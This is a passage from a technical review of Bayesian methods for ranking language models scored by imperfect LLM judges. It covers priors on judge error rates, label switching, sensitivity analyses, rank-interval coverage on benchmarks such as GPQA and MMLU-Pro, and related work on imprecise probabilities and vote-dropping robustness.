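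With βmax at 0, all weights are equally likely. If a judge makes no mistakes on answers that deserve a 1, this prior implies that on average it correctly scores 61% of the answers that deserve a 3. With βmax at 20 and ρ at 0.5, this average rises to 92%. A high βmax doesn't exclude bad judges, though, since ρ can still be close to 0. Vossler and colleagues use a βmax of 0 for their main results and raise it as far as 20 in the sensitivity analysis.

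The prior is on the arrows, and so on the relative positions of the judge's columns, because an evaluator usually has some idea of how the judge treats good answers compared with bad ones, but doesn't know its exact error rates. In the simplex picture, these relative positions determine the slopes of the lines between the columns, and the ranking depends on those slopes.

### The constancy prior

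*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that constancy is an unsafe assumption for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another. The paper recommends correcting scores only where hand-checked examples cover the agent being scored, and otherwise reporting a set of possible ranks. Vossler and colleagues have no hand-checked examples, so they let error rates depart from constancy by a random amount.

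The most direct way would be to give every judge a slightly different confusion matrix for each candidate. Vossler and colleagues change the candidate's shares instead, because this needs fewer unknowns. If πₖ is the list of true shares for candidate k, the likelihood for judge j uses

πₖⱼ = (1 − WₖRⱼ)πₖ + WₖRⱼZₖ

The model's random effects are Zₖ, Wₖ and Rⱼ. Zₖ is a list of shares that gives the direction in which the judges misjudge candidate k. Wₖ is a number between 0 and 1 for the candidate, Rⱼ is another for judge j, and their product determines how far the scores move in that direction. The ranking still uses the true shares πₖ.

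The setting ω controls the size of the random effects. Wₖ has a Beta(ωK, K) prior and Rⱼ a Beta(ωJ, J) prior, where K is the number of candidates and J the number of judges. At ω = 0 both factors are zero and constancy holds exactly. Otherwise each has a mean of ω/(1 + ω). Vossler and colleagues describe the random effects as about one half at ω = 1 and about 90% at ω = 8, but these are the means of a single factor. The formula multiplies two independent factors, so the average weight on Zₖ is the square:

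| ω | Mean of Wₖ or Rⱼ | Mean of WₖRⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

So at ω = 1, the prior replaces about a quarter of a candidate's shares, not half. A reader relying on the published description would think the ranking had passed a harder test than it had.

The other setting, δ, contains the Dirichlet parameters for Zₖ, which control the direction of the misjudgment. To look for inflated scores on a three-level scale, Vossler and colleagues suggest (1, 4, 10). The shares in Zₖ then average 7%, 27% and 67%, for an average score of 2.6. Suppose that half of a candidate's answers deserve a 1, 30% a 2 and 20% a 3, for a true average of 1.7. With a quarter of the weight on Zₖ, the shares used in the likelihood give an average score of about 1.93.

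A stronger candidate gains less from this, and one with a true average above 2.6 would lose slightly. The setting therefore describes judges that overrate weak candidates, and its main effect is to bring the candidates' scores closer together. This alone would not change their order, but each candidate has its own Zₖ and Wₖ, and these differences make the order uncertain because they matter more when the scores are close. With the inflation setting, a known confusion matrix and both factors at their means, random variation in Zₖ gives a candidate's true average a standard deviation of about 0.05 points at ω = 1 and nearly 0.6 points at ω = 8.

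The prior leaves out some ways constancy can fail. All judges share the same Zₖ for a candidate, so one judge can't overrate the candidate while another underrates it. This matters less because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. The factor Wₖ also varies little when there are many candidates. With 19 candidates and ω = 1, it nearly always lies between 0.34 and 0.66, so the prior gives almost no probability to the case where the judges treat 18 candidates fairly and badly misjudge one.

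### Three priors on the same benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues compared the graph prior with two other priors for judge quality. They used GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics problems, which the judges grade on three levels). One, a diagonal-heavy prior, favours confusion matrices with large entries on the diagonal, where the judge's score equals the true score. The other, a mixing prior, allows swapped labels.

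Both alternative priors failed badly on at least one benchmark. With the diagonal-heavy prior, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings on GPQA was −0.558, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. With the mixing prior, the correlation on MMLU-Pro was −0.886. The 2025 preprint's main results, which used the graph prior, had correlations of about 0.82 on both benchmarks.

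The mixing prior failed because it allows for a judge that tends to pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Pass-or-fail scores fit such a judge and the reversed ranking just as well as they fit the actual judge and the true ranking. If the MMLU-Pro ranking had been reversed, its correlation with the true ranking would have been 0.886, so the scores contained most of the information about the order, but the analysis got the direction wrong.

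A diagonal-heavy prior looks like a natural protection against this, and other researchers use something similar. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prior for human raters because raters who have passed training or screening are generally correct. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its search for the annotators' error rates from a nearly diagonal matrix. This start gave better results than the best of 30 random starts, and it kept the labels from swapping because it was close to the right labelling.

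A prior that favors the diagonal of the judge's confusion matrix makes swapped labels less probable but doesn't exclude them, and the protection is weak when the candidates are close together. Suppose one pass-or-fail judge grades 19 candidates on unlimited questions, and their pass rates run from 0.60 to 0.70. Suppose also that the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers each have a Beta(2, 1) prior (mean two thirds), and that the candidates' accuracies have uniform priors. The posterior probability of the reversed order is still about 38%. A Beta(9, 1) prior (mean 0.9) lowers it to about 2%, but few people would expect a small model to grade 90% of GPQA answers correctly. On such hard questions, a judge may well pass more than half of the wrong answers, in which case the largest entry in the wrong-answer column is off the diagonal.

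The sampler can make this problem worse. With a lot of data, the correct and reversed solutions form two separate modes of the posterior, and a chain that starts in one will rarely cross to the other. The share of draws from each mode then depends largely on where the chains started rather than on the modes' posterior probabilities. This may be part of what happened on GPQA. Reversing that ranking would give a correlation of only 0.558, well below 0.82, so the labels probably did not swap cleanly. The chains may have disagreed, or the labels may have swapped for only some groups of questions.

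Comparing the chains will show whether they disagree, but not whether all four have converged to the wrong mode. Stan's *Bayesian Latent Class Models and Handling of Label Switching* uses a convergence check that tolerates swapped labels. That is sensible if the labels are arbitrary names for groups, but in a ranking the labels determine which model comes first.

Despite these failures, both alternative priors could show high coverage. Suppose, for example, that three of four chains find the reversed order of 19 candidates and one finds the correct order. The candidate that is truly 3rd is then 17th in three quarters of the draws and 3rd in the rest, so its average place is 13.5 and its 95% rank interval runs from 3rd to 17th. Across all candidates, the ranking by average place is exactly backwards, but every interval contains the true rank. Coverage can therefore be 100% even when the correlation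 is −1, so neither figure is informative without the other and the width of the intervals.

### What "minimally informative" can mean

Vossler and colleagues argue that their prior adds only the information needed to rank the candidates. The comparison partly supports this. The mixing prior was more permissive in the one respect that mattered, which made its ranking useless. The diagonal-heavy prior contained more information about the judge's error rates but did not determine the direction. A prior's overall informativeness is therefore a poor guide to whether it will produce a sensible ranking, which depends on whether the prior contains the particular information that the data lack.

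A flat prior has the same difficulty. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses uniform priors, which it calls uninformed, for an automated judge's accuracy on positive and on negative items. Under these priors, the judge has a 50% chance of grading backwards. This does no harm there because the model includes human annotations of the items, which determine which label is which. Without any human labels, the same priors would make both directions of the ranking equally likely.

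Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example in which two neutral-looking priors disagree. In an HIV study of 787 people, 36 test results were missing, and the observed data can't show whether infected people were more likely to have a missing result. Gustafson compares a model that allows for this with one that assumes results went missing at random, and gives each a flat prior. The data still shift the odds by a factor of 3.7 in favour of missing at random, because the priors imply different assumptions about how many results would be missing. The flat prior in the first model makes such a small share of missing results unlikely, while the flat prior in the second treats every share as equally likely. The small share therefore counts as evidence for the second model, even though it is irrelevant to whether results went missing at random.

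The graph prior also has side effects on scales with three levels. In the earlier example, the order of candidates C and D depends on how the judge scores answers that deserve a 2. The generous judge gives 5% of these answers a 1 and 20% a 3, while the harsh judge gives 20% a 1 and 5% a 3. Both make almost no mistakes on answers that deserve a 1 or a 3. The graph prior gives the two judges' middle columns the same probability density, as one might expect from a neutral prior that treats the judges alike.

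It then builds the last column from the middle one. To make the last column nearly perfect, almost all the probability on score 1 must move to score 3, so the weights on the arrows to scores 1 and 2 must both be close to zero. The harsh judge has four times as much probability to move, so each of the two weights must be four times closer to zero. That makes the generous judge 4 × 4 = 16 times as probable as the harsh one. If these were the only two possibilities, the posterior probability that C is better would approach 16/17, or 94%, without any evidence about the judge's leniency. Raising βmax would not change this, because it affects both judges equally.

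The ratio depends on the error rates in the example, and in a real analysis the prior covers many other confusion matrices. But varying only βmax would never reveal that the prior favours lenient judges. A better test for a three-level scale would also reverse the construction, starting with the column for the highest score and moving probability downwards, so that the prior favours harsh judges.

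### An assumption that the scores cannot test

The graph prior may succeed only because it rules out the reversed order, and if that assumption is wrong, more scores can't correct it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) cites Dennis Lindley's remark that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for Bayesians. The posterior is no harder to compute, but a user who sees a 99% probability for first place can't tell how much of it came from the scores.

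Gustafson studies the alternative of assuming that a restriction perhaps holds. An evaluator could give the judge a 95% probability of grading in the right direction and a 5% probability of grading backwards. With one pass-or-fail judge, uniform priors on the accuracies and mirror-image priors for the two cases, the 5% would never change, however many answers the judge scored. In a field of 19 with a clear leader, the leader would end up first with probability 95% and last with probability 5%. Its 95% rank interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, would run from 1st to 19th. The narrow intervals of the graph prior therefore depend on treating a backwards judge as impossible rather than unlikely.

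The prior's assumption is very weak on a pass-or-fail benchmark, because the judge only has to pass right answers more often than wrong ones, by any margin. Even in the worst case Fiedler reports, where Mistral Large's bias reversed the order of two models, the judge did slightly better than guessing on both models' answers. Anyone who ranks models by their average judge score relies on the same assumption, usually without stating it. Vossler and colleagues state it, and they don't need the much stronger assumption that the scores are right on average.

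The assumption can also be checked with a few answers whose true grades are known. If a judge passes 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, a sample of 20 right and 20 wrong answers will show the correct direction, a higher pass rate for right answers, more than 99% of the time. Only judges that barely beat guessing require a much larger sample, and they are poor choices anyway. For a judge that passes 80% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, the sample needs roughly 130 answers of each kind to show the correct direction 95% of the time.

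The defence is weaker on scales with three or more levels, where the direction alone does not determine the order, so the ranking of similar candidates also depends on side effects like the tilt towards generous judges. It is also weaker because a judge that grades well overall may grade backwards on some group of questions, such as those built around a misconception that its grades reflect. Vossler and colleagues analyse difficulty levels and subjects separately, so the judge has to grade in the right direction within every group. An evaluator who follows them should therefore spread the known answers over the groups, with most in the hardest.

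## How rankings change when the priors change

A ranking based on LLM judges depends partly on the priors, so an evaluator needs to know how far it would move under other reasonable ones. For evaluators who know little about their judges, Vossler and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in three steps:

1. Fit the model with ω at 0, which makes constancy hold exactly, and βmax at 5, which describes moderately accurate judges.
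2. Raise ω from 0 to 8 with βmax fixed, so that the judges may treat the candidates more and more differently.
3. Put ω back to 0 and vary βmax from 0 to 20, so that the prior favours more or less accurate judges.

If the ranking stays much the same across the range of settings, they consider it reliable. If it changes, the evaluator can narrow the range using other knowledge about the judges, or pay for some true grades. Their experiments use a slightly different baseline, with βmax at 0 instead of 5, but βmax had almost no effect.

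### Results on five benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues ran the analysis on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, and on two benchmarks that human raters have also scored: MTBench (conversations) and SummEval (summaries of news articles). They set ω to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and computed the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the baseline. If d is the number of places a candidate moves and n is the number of candidates, the correlation is

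ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

so the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

√((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6)

With 19 candidates, a correlation of 0.95 between two rankings means that candidates typically move about 1.7 places, and a correlation of 0.77 means they move about 3.7. Shuffling the candidates at random would typically move them about 7.7 places.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Score levels | Correlation with the baseline as ω rises to 8 | Typical shift in places |
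|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTBench | 6 | 5 | Stays above 0.95 | 0 |
| SummEval | 12 | 5 | Stays above 0.95 | Less than 1.1 |
| GPQA | 18 | 2 | Stays above 0.95 | Less than 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 | 3 | Falls to 0.86 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19 | 2 | Falls to 0.77 | 3.7 |

The shift on MTBench is exactly zero because swapping even two neighbours among six candidates would lower the correlation to 0.943.

Changing βmax left the correlation above 0.99 on all five benchmarks. Vossler and colleagues conclude that the scores contain enough information to overwhelm the prior on judge accuracy. That can't explain the result on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong. If constancy holds exactly, any judge that does better than guessing puts the candidates on these benchmarks in the right order, so the ranking wouldn't depend on βmax even if the scores contained no information about the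 judge's error rates. The result is more informative for the three benchmarks with longer scales, although changing βmax doesn't test whether the judges are generous or harsh.

The effect of ω depends mostly on how far apart the candidates are. On MTBench's two-turn conversations, GPT-4o mini gave the four candidates from other developers average scores of about 1.7, 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4 out of 5. A judge would have to treat two of them very differently to reverse their order. On Omni-MATH, the candidates cluster in the middle of the simplex and their score distributions overlap. The posterior there includes judge triangles of many shapes. The MMLU-Pro candidates also lie close together, near the high-accuracy end.

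Most of the change in the MMLU-Pro ranking happens above ω = 4, where the random shares outweigh a candidate's true shares on average. An evaluator who finds such erratic judges implausible could reasonably stop at a lower ω, where the ranking is much steadier. A ranking that changes with the prior isn't necessarily wrong. In the final results, the MMLU-Pro ranking agreed with the answer key slightly better than the GPQA ranking did.

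### What one correlation can hide

An evaluator who wants to pick one model should check the top places directly, because the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings can stay high when the leader falls. If the leader among 19 candidates drops to 8th and the seven candidates behind it each move up a place, the correlation is 0.95. It is also 0.95 if the 12th candidate drops to last, a change few buyers would care about. The correlation can exceed 0.99 even when the leader falls to third.

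The correlation also compares only the best-guess ranking at each setting and ignores how certain that ranking is. Suppose candidates A and B have pass rates of 0.67 and 0.61 from one judge on unlimited questions. Under constancy, A is certainly better. Now suppose random shares, with all values equally likely, replace a quarter of each candidate's true shares. If the judge passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the accuracies have uniform priors, the probability that B is better rises from zero to 27%. But A remains the best guess however large the replaced part is, because the prior on the distortion is the same for both candidates, so the correlation would stay at 1. Rank intervals at each value of ω, or each candidate's probability of being first, would show the growing uncertainty.

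The same example shows a weakness in varying one setting at a time. If the judge passes 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, the probability that B is better is only 10%, because the models' pass rates now imply a gap of 15 points under constancy instead of 7, and a larger gap is harder to reverse. So the judge's accuracy affects confidence in the order once constancy fails, but the protocol varies βmax only at ω = 0. An evaluator could instead run every combination of the two settings, which takes only 25 fits with five values of each.

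Two other choices stay fixed. One is δ, which controls the direction of the judges' errors. Vossler and colleagues suggest values for judges that score too high, score too low or avoid extreme scores, but their experiments use only the setting for judges that score too high. The setting for judges that avoid extreme scores is worth testing on three-level scales, where this kind of error can reverse a ranking.

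The form of the prior matters far more than βmax. On Omni-MATH, the correlation with the reference ranking was 0.81 with the graph prior, 0.25 with the diagonal-heavy prior and −0.76 with the mixing prior. The mixing prior did as well as the graph prior on the full GPQA data, with a correlation of 0.92, but this could have been luck, since its 95% range over 50 resampled versions of the data ran from −0.94 to 0.90. Varying βmax would not have revealed this risk, because the graph prior excludes judges that grade backwards, whatever the value of βmax.

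### Three ways to report doubt about a prior

In the earlier three-level example, candidate C is better if the judge is generous, and D is better if the judge is harsh. The evaluator could report each result separately. Readers would then see which assumption decides the ranking, but they would get no overall probability that C is better than D.

A hyperprior produces a single probability, such as the 70% for C when the generous judge has a prior probability of 70%. Vossler and colleagues compute their final rankings this way, by averaging over ω and βmax, and the resulting intervals cover the true ranks more often than those of standard methods. Averaging gives more weight to settings that fit the data better. If all settings fit equally well, the weights come from the hyperprior alone.

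An evaluator who can't defend 70% might say only that the probability that the judge is generous is between 40% and 90%. The probability that C is better then also lies between 40% and 90%. This range is an envelope over a set of priors. It avoids a precise number that nobody can justify, but it may be too wide to help with a decision, and someone still has to choose the set of priors.

### Envelopes in HIP-LLM

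*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) computes envelopes of this kind with a method called HIP-LLM. Imprecise probability means updating every prior in a set and reporting the lowest and highest results. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. With a Beta(2, 2) prior, the posterior mean probability of heads is 0.36. If each parameter of the prior may be anything from 1 to 3, the posterior mean lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow. With 30 heads in 100 tosses, the range shrinks to 0.30 to 0.32.

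HIP-LLM uses a set of priors to estimate a model's accuracy on several types of task. Within a domain such as coding, the accuracy on each type of task follows a Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν) distribution. μ is the expected accuracy in the domain, and a larger ν makes the accuracies more alike, so results on one type of task have more effect on the estimates for the others. μ has a Beta(a, b) prior, and ν has a Gamma(c, d) prior with mean c/d. The evaluator supplies only a range for each of a, b, c and d.

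The program samples 160 combinations per domain from these ranges and computes a posterior for each. For every possible accuracy, it records the lowest and highest posterior probability that the model's accuracy is below that value. It also combines the domains, weighting each by how often users bring that kind of task.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Raising a from 8 to 16 with b at 4 increases the prior mean of μ from 0.67 to 0.80, which moved the envelope for overall accuracy upwards but hardly changed its width. The ranges for c and d mainly affected the width. The comparison between the models is less trustworthy because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, GPT-4o got 55% on the reading benchmark RACE-H while the others got at least 82%, which would put it last overall, but the text ranks it second.

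In a simulation with a known overall accuracy of 58.6%, HIP-LLM's 90% interval was 6.5 percentage points wide with 1,900 questions, compared with 5.8 for separate uniform priors. With 19,000 questions, the widths were 1.9 and 1.8, so the extra width from doubt about the prior shrank with more data. Some of the medians printed for the larger simulation lie outside their own intervals, so they must be wrong. With 1,900 questions, the posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% across the set of priors. That range excluded the true value, but the 90% interval contained it. A range of medians across priors therefore can't replace an interval that also includes sampling error. The paper reports only one result for each sample size and set of task weights, so it doesn't measure coverage.

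Computing a separate envelope for each model can also make a ranking look more uncertain than it is. If model A gets 14 of 20 questions right and model B gets 12, and both parameters of their shared Beta prior range from 1 to 5, A's posterior mean lies between 0.58 and 0.73 and B's between 0.50 and 0.65. These ranges overlap, but A's mean is higher than B's by 2/(20 + α + β) under every shared prior Beta(α, β). HIP-LLM analyses each model separately, but for a ranking, the evaluator should compute the envelope for the difference between two models or for each model's probability of being first.

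HIP-LLM's envelopes shrink as more data are added because it assumes that the grades are correct and leaves grading errors to future work. An envelope over a judge's unknown error rates could stay wide even with unlimited data, as it does for C and D.

### How fast a prior on accuracy loses its influence

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the effect of a prior when grades are correct and data are scarce. Their program predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark after seeing at most 31 graded answers. The prior has a mean m and a weight κ, which works like a number of imaginary answers. After s successes in n answers, the prediction is

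p = (κm + s) / (κ + n)

Two priors with the same weight but different means m and m′ therefore give predictions that differ by

|p − p′| = κ/(κ + n) × |m − m′|

Suppose two evaluators both use κ = 2, but one starts from a prior mean of 0.1 and the other from 0.9. After two successes in three answers, they predict 0.44 and 0.76. After 31 answers, their predictions differ by less than 0.05, whatever the answers were.

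Ergun and colleagues replayed the predictions for 79 system-benchmark pairs, with eight random selections of questions for each. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. After 31 answers, prior means from 0.1 to 0.9 all scored between 0.174 and 0.175. Raising κ to 32 worsened the score to 0.192, because the prior still had half the weight.

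The study's main prior used means estimated from 17.7 million public results. Averaged over the six stages from no answers to 31, it scored 0.2003, while a prior with a mean of 0.5 scored 0.1996. The data from other evaluations gave no benefit here, perhaps because 46 of the 79 pairs had no usable mean for their own model and used a general average instead. The study did not test the coverage of intervals.

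Under this formula, a prior can't change the ranking if all systems share it and have the same number of graded answers. If the prior means differ and κ is 2, a system with one success fewer than its rival can overtake it only if its prior mean is more than 0.5 higher. With κ at 32, an advantage of just over 0.03 is enough. An evaluator who uses past results as a prior should therefore keep κ small, or the new ranking may largely repeat the old one.

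### Dropping votes instead of changing priors

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few observations. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. It covers Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and several similar platforms. These rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

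Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses a derivative to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. It then removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to check whether the ranking reverses. The search can miss sets of votes that matter only in combination, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile.

The last column of the table uses a more cautious ranking, in which one model ranks below another only if its bootstrap confidence interval lies entirely below the other's. Several models can then tie for first place, and the column gives the number of dropped votes that changed which models were in first place.

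| Platform and voters | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Dropped to change the cautious first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena, people | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena changed which of two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, a user preferred a much weaker model's answer, once on packaging Python code and once on C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 rated GPT-4's answers clearly better. That is a poor reason to delete the votes, because the search that found them looked only for votes that hurt one of the two GPT-4 versions, and equally odd votes may have hurt the other.

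In large datasets, dropping a small percentage of the votes is normally enough to erase a lead of two standard errors. If one model beats another by 5,100 votes to 4,900, it leads by two standard errors, and dropping 200 of its wins (2% of all votes) erases the lead. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 2,000 votes, or 0.2%. Part of MT-bench's apparent robustness may therefore come from its small size. Huang and colleagues attribute the robustness to expert voters and carefully chosen questions, but MT-bench also has only six models, with wide gaps between them.

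The number of votes needed to change the leader depends on the gap between the top models. When Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 dropped votes instead of two. When they removed the models in 2nd to 5th place, it took 63. Deleting a random 1% of the original votes changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, but never did so on the other platforms. The two-vote result is best read as a near tie between two versions of GPT-4, which a rank interval from 1st to 2nd would also have shown.

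Neither rankings from LLM judges nor rankings from people were consistently more fragile. But checking whether a ranking changes when a handful of votes are dropped can't show whether the judges are right. If an LLM judge favours long answers in every comparison, the bias is spread over thousands of votes, and dropping a few won't reveal it.

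## Coverage of rank intervals on benchmarks with known answers or human ratings

A ranking can stay the same under every prior an evaluator tries and still be wrong. Vossler and colleagues therefore tested their 95% rank intervals on five benchmarks where the true ranks are available from another source. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of candidates whose interval contained the true rank.

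### Where the true ranks come from

The judges first graded the answers without a key, as they would in practice. Vossler and colleagues then obtained true scores for the same answers in one of three ways:

- For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, they used the answer keys.
- For MTBench and SummEval, they used human ratings. SummEval's raters scored each summary on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, so there are four rankings of the same 12 summarization models.
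- For Omni-MATH, they had the judges grade the answers again, this time with a reference solution in the prompt.

Vossler and colleagues chose two mid-sized models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, as judges because they are imperfect. SummEval already had scores from three older judges (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B). The candidates on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

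The Bayesian intervals average over the settings for judge quality and constancy. Two of the comparison methods also produce intervals. The bootstrap resamples the questions and ranks the candidates by average judge score each time. The Bradley–Terry method turns the scores into wins, losses and ties between pairs of candidates and bootstraps the resulting ranking. Both methods allow for chance in the choice of questions but treat the judges' scores as correct.

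### The results

The ranges in brackets show how much coverage varied over resampled versions of the data.

| Benchmark | Rank intervals | Bayesian | Bootstrap | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 18 | 0.889 (0.72–0.94) | 0.556 (0.51–0.83) | 0.389 (0.39–0.67) |
| MMLU-Pro | 19 | 1.000 (0.90–1.00) | 0.474 (0.49–0.68) | 0.474 (0.38–0.58) |
| Omni-MATH | 19 | 0.737 (0.37–0.79) | 0.368 (0.37–0.47) | 0.368 (0.37–0.42) |
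| SummEval | 48 | 0.917 (0.67–0.95) | 0.729 (0.65–0.96) | 0.771 (0.61–0.91) |
| MTBench | 6 | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 1.000 (0.67–1.00) |

In total, 99 of the 110 Bayesian intervals (90%) contained the true rank, compared with 67 of the bootstrap intervals (61%). The bootstrap coverage on MMLU-Pro lies just outside its range, so the ranges are not ordinary confidence intervals for coverage.

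The other two comparison methods were a simple average of the judges' scores and a single-judge score. They give each candidate one rank instead of a range, so their "coverage" appears to be the share of candidates ranked exactly right. This coverage was 13% on GPQA and between 21% and 29% on the next three benchmarks in the table.

The Bayesian method improved the order of the candidates less than it improved coverage. Its Spearman correlation with the true ranking was 0.940 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.884 for the simple average, and it was also ahead on Omni-MATH (0.791 against 0.767) and MTBench (1.000 against 0.943). Vossler and colleagues report consistently higher correlations for their method, but their table has two exceptions. On GPQA the simple average reached 0.922 and the Bayesian method 0.916, and on SummEval Bradley–Terry reached 0.902 and the Bayesian method 0.888.

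### Is this 95% coverage?

With so few candidates, the share of intervals that contain the true rank can differ a lot from 95% by chance. If each interval had a 95% chance of containing the true rank and the misses were independent, two or more misses among the 18 GPQA candidates would happen about 23% of the time, and four or more among SummEval's 48 intervals about 22% of the time. These results are unremarkable, as is the full coverage on MMLU-Pro and MTBench. The five misses among 19 candidates on Omni-MATH would happen only about 0.2% of the time, and the bootstrap's eight misses on GPQA about once in a million.

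These probabilities are only a guide, because the misses are not independent. If one candidate is placed too high, another must be placed too low, and a judge that misscores one style of answer can misplace several candidates. In an extreme case, all 19 intervals might be right on 95% of benchmarks and all wrong on the other 5%. Coverage would average 95%, but 5% of benchmarks would have five or more misses. Nominal coverage is defined over repeated datasets, and there are only five here, which share some judges and many candidates.

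Two features of the test should make 95% coverage easier to reach. First, a rank interval consists of whole places, so it usually contains more than 95% of the posterior. If a candidate is 1st with probability 60%, 2nd with 38% and 3rd with 2%, its interval runs from 1st to 2nd and contains 98%. Second, the true ranks come from the same answers that the judges graded, so luck in the draw of questions affects both rankings alike, yet the intervals still allow for it. The shortfall on Omni-MATH is therefore somewhat more serious than it looks from the count of misses.

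However, LLM judges also produced the "true" ranking for Omni-MATH. A reference solution helps a judge check whether a final answer is right, but the judge may still favour a certain style of argument. A bias that affects both rounds of grading would make coverage look too high, while mistakes in the second round would probably make it look too low. The coverage of 0.737 measures how often the intervals contain the ranks that the judges' own grades produce when they have a reference solution. Human grades for a sample of the answers would show how close the judges' ranking is to the true one.

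Small changes in the analysis also affect coverage. The paper's appendix compares priors using the same Bayesian model, among others, but reports coverage of 0.833 on GPQA and 0.895 on MMLU-Pro instead of 0.889 and 1.000, a difference of one candidate on GPQA and two on MMLU-Pro. Three or more misses among 18 candidates would happen about 6% of the time under the same assumptions, so even the GPQA result is less reassuring than it first appears.

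The evidence is consistent with coverage near 95% on four benchmarks and suggests lower coverage on Omni-MATH. The evidence is much stronger that the Bayesian intervals are more reliable than intervals that ignore the judges' errors.

### Coverage and width

In the plots of the GPQA results, the Bayesian intervals are much wider than the others, but the results tables don't give average widths. Without them, we can't tell how much of the extra coverage comes from better placement of the intervals and how much from their greater width.

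The interval score, which Arawjo uses to compare methods for evalstats, combines coverage and width. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, and lower is better. In a field of 19, an interval from 1st to 19th always scores 18. If another method gives intervals four places wide, and 18 of them contain the true rank while one misses by a single place, its average score is 4 + 40/19, or about 6.1. If five of the 19 intervals missed by one place each, the average would be 14.5, not much better than the 18 for intervals that cover every rank. Reporting this score for the five benchmarks would make the comparison with the bootstrap far more informative.

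### Judges that favour their own family

Vossler and colleagues also tested what happens when judges favour models from their own family. The human-rated MTBench data contained only weak evidence of such a bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an early Claude model an average of 4.54 out of 5 and GPT-4 an average of 4.44, a gap smaller than its standard error. GPT-4o mini slightly preferred GPT-4.

They therefore added a much stronger bias to the GPQA scores. When a Claude judge graded a Claude candidate or a GPT judge graded a GPT candidate, they changed each verdict of "incorrect" or "unsure" to "correct" with probability 80%. If Haiku had passed 40% of a Claude candidate's answers, it would now pass about 88%. Five of the 18 candidates are Claude or GPT models.

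| Method | Coverage | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, adjusted for self-preference | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Bayesian, unadjusted | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Bootstrap | 0.519 | 0.680 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.482 | 0.673 |
| Single judge | 0.148 | 0.683 |
| Simple average | 0.056 | 0.680 |

The adjustment is presumably the model's usual rule of leaving out the scores that judges give to models in their own family. If so, it removes the scores that the experiment altered, and the good result is almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison would leave these scores out of the bootstrap as well. The experiment also can't show what happens if a judge favours unrelated models that write like it, since an evaluator would not know which scores to leave out in that case.

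Without the adjustment, coverage fell to 61% even though the model's random effects allow for inflated scores. This is probably because their prior assumes similar distortion for all candidates, whereas here the judges badly misjudged five and scored the other 13 fairly. An evaluator who suspects that a judge favours particular candidates should therefore drop those scores rather than rely on the random effects.

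### Correcting a judge with a few true grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) replaces assumptions about a judge with a small sample of true grades. The judge grades all of a candidate's answers, and people or an answer key grade a random sample of them. Fiedler writes the estimate of the candidate's accuracy as

θ̂ = Y + λ(p − p′)

Here Y is the share of sampled answers that are correct, p′ is the share of sampled answers that the judge passes, and p is the share of the remaining answers that the judge passes. In plain PPI, λ is 1, so the estimate is the judge's pass rate p plus Y − p′, which corrects for the judge's average error.

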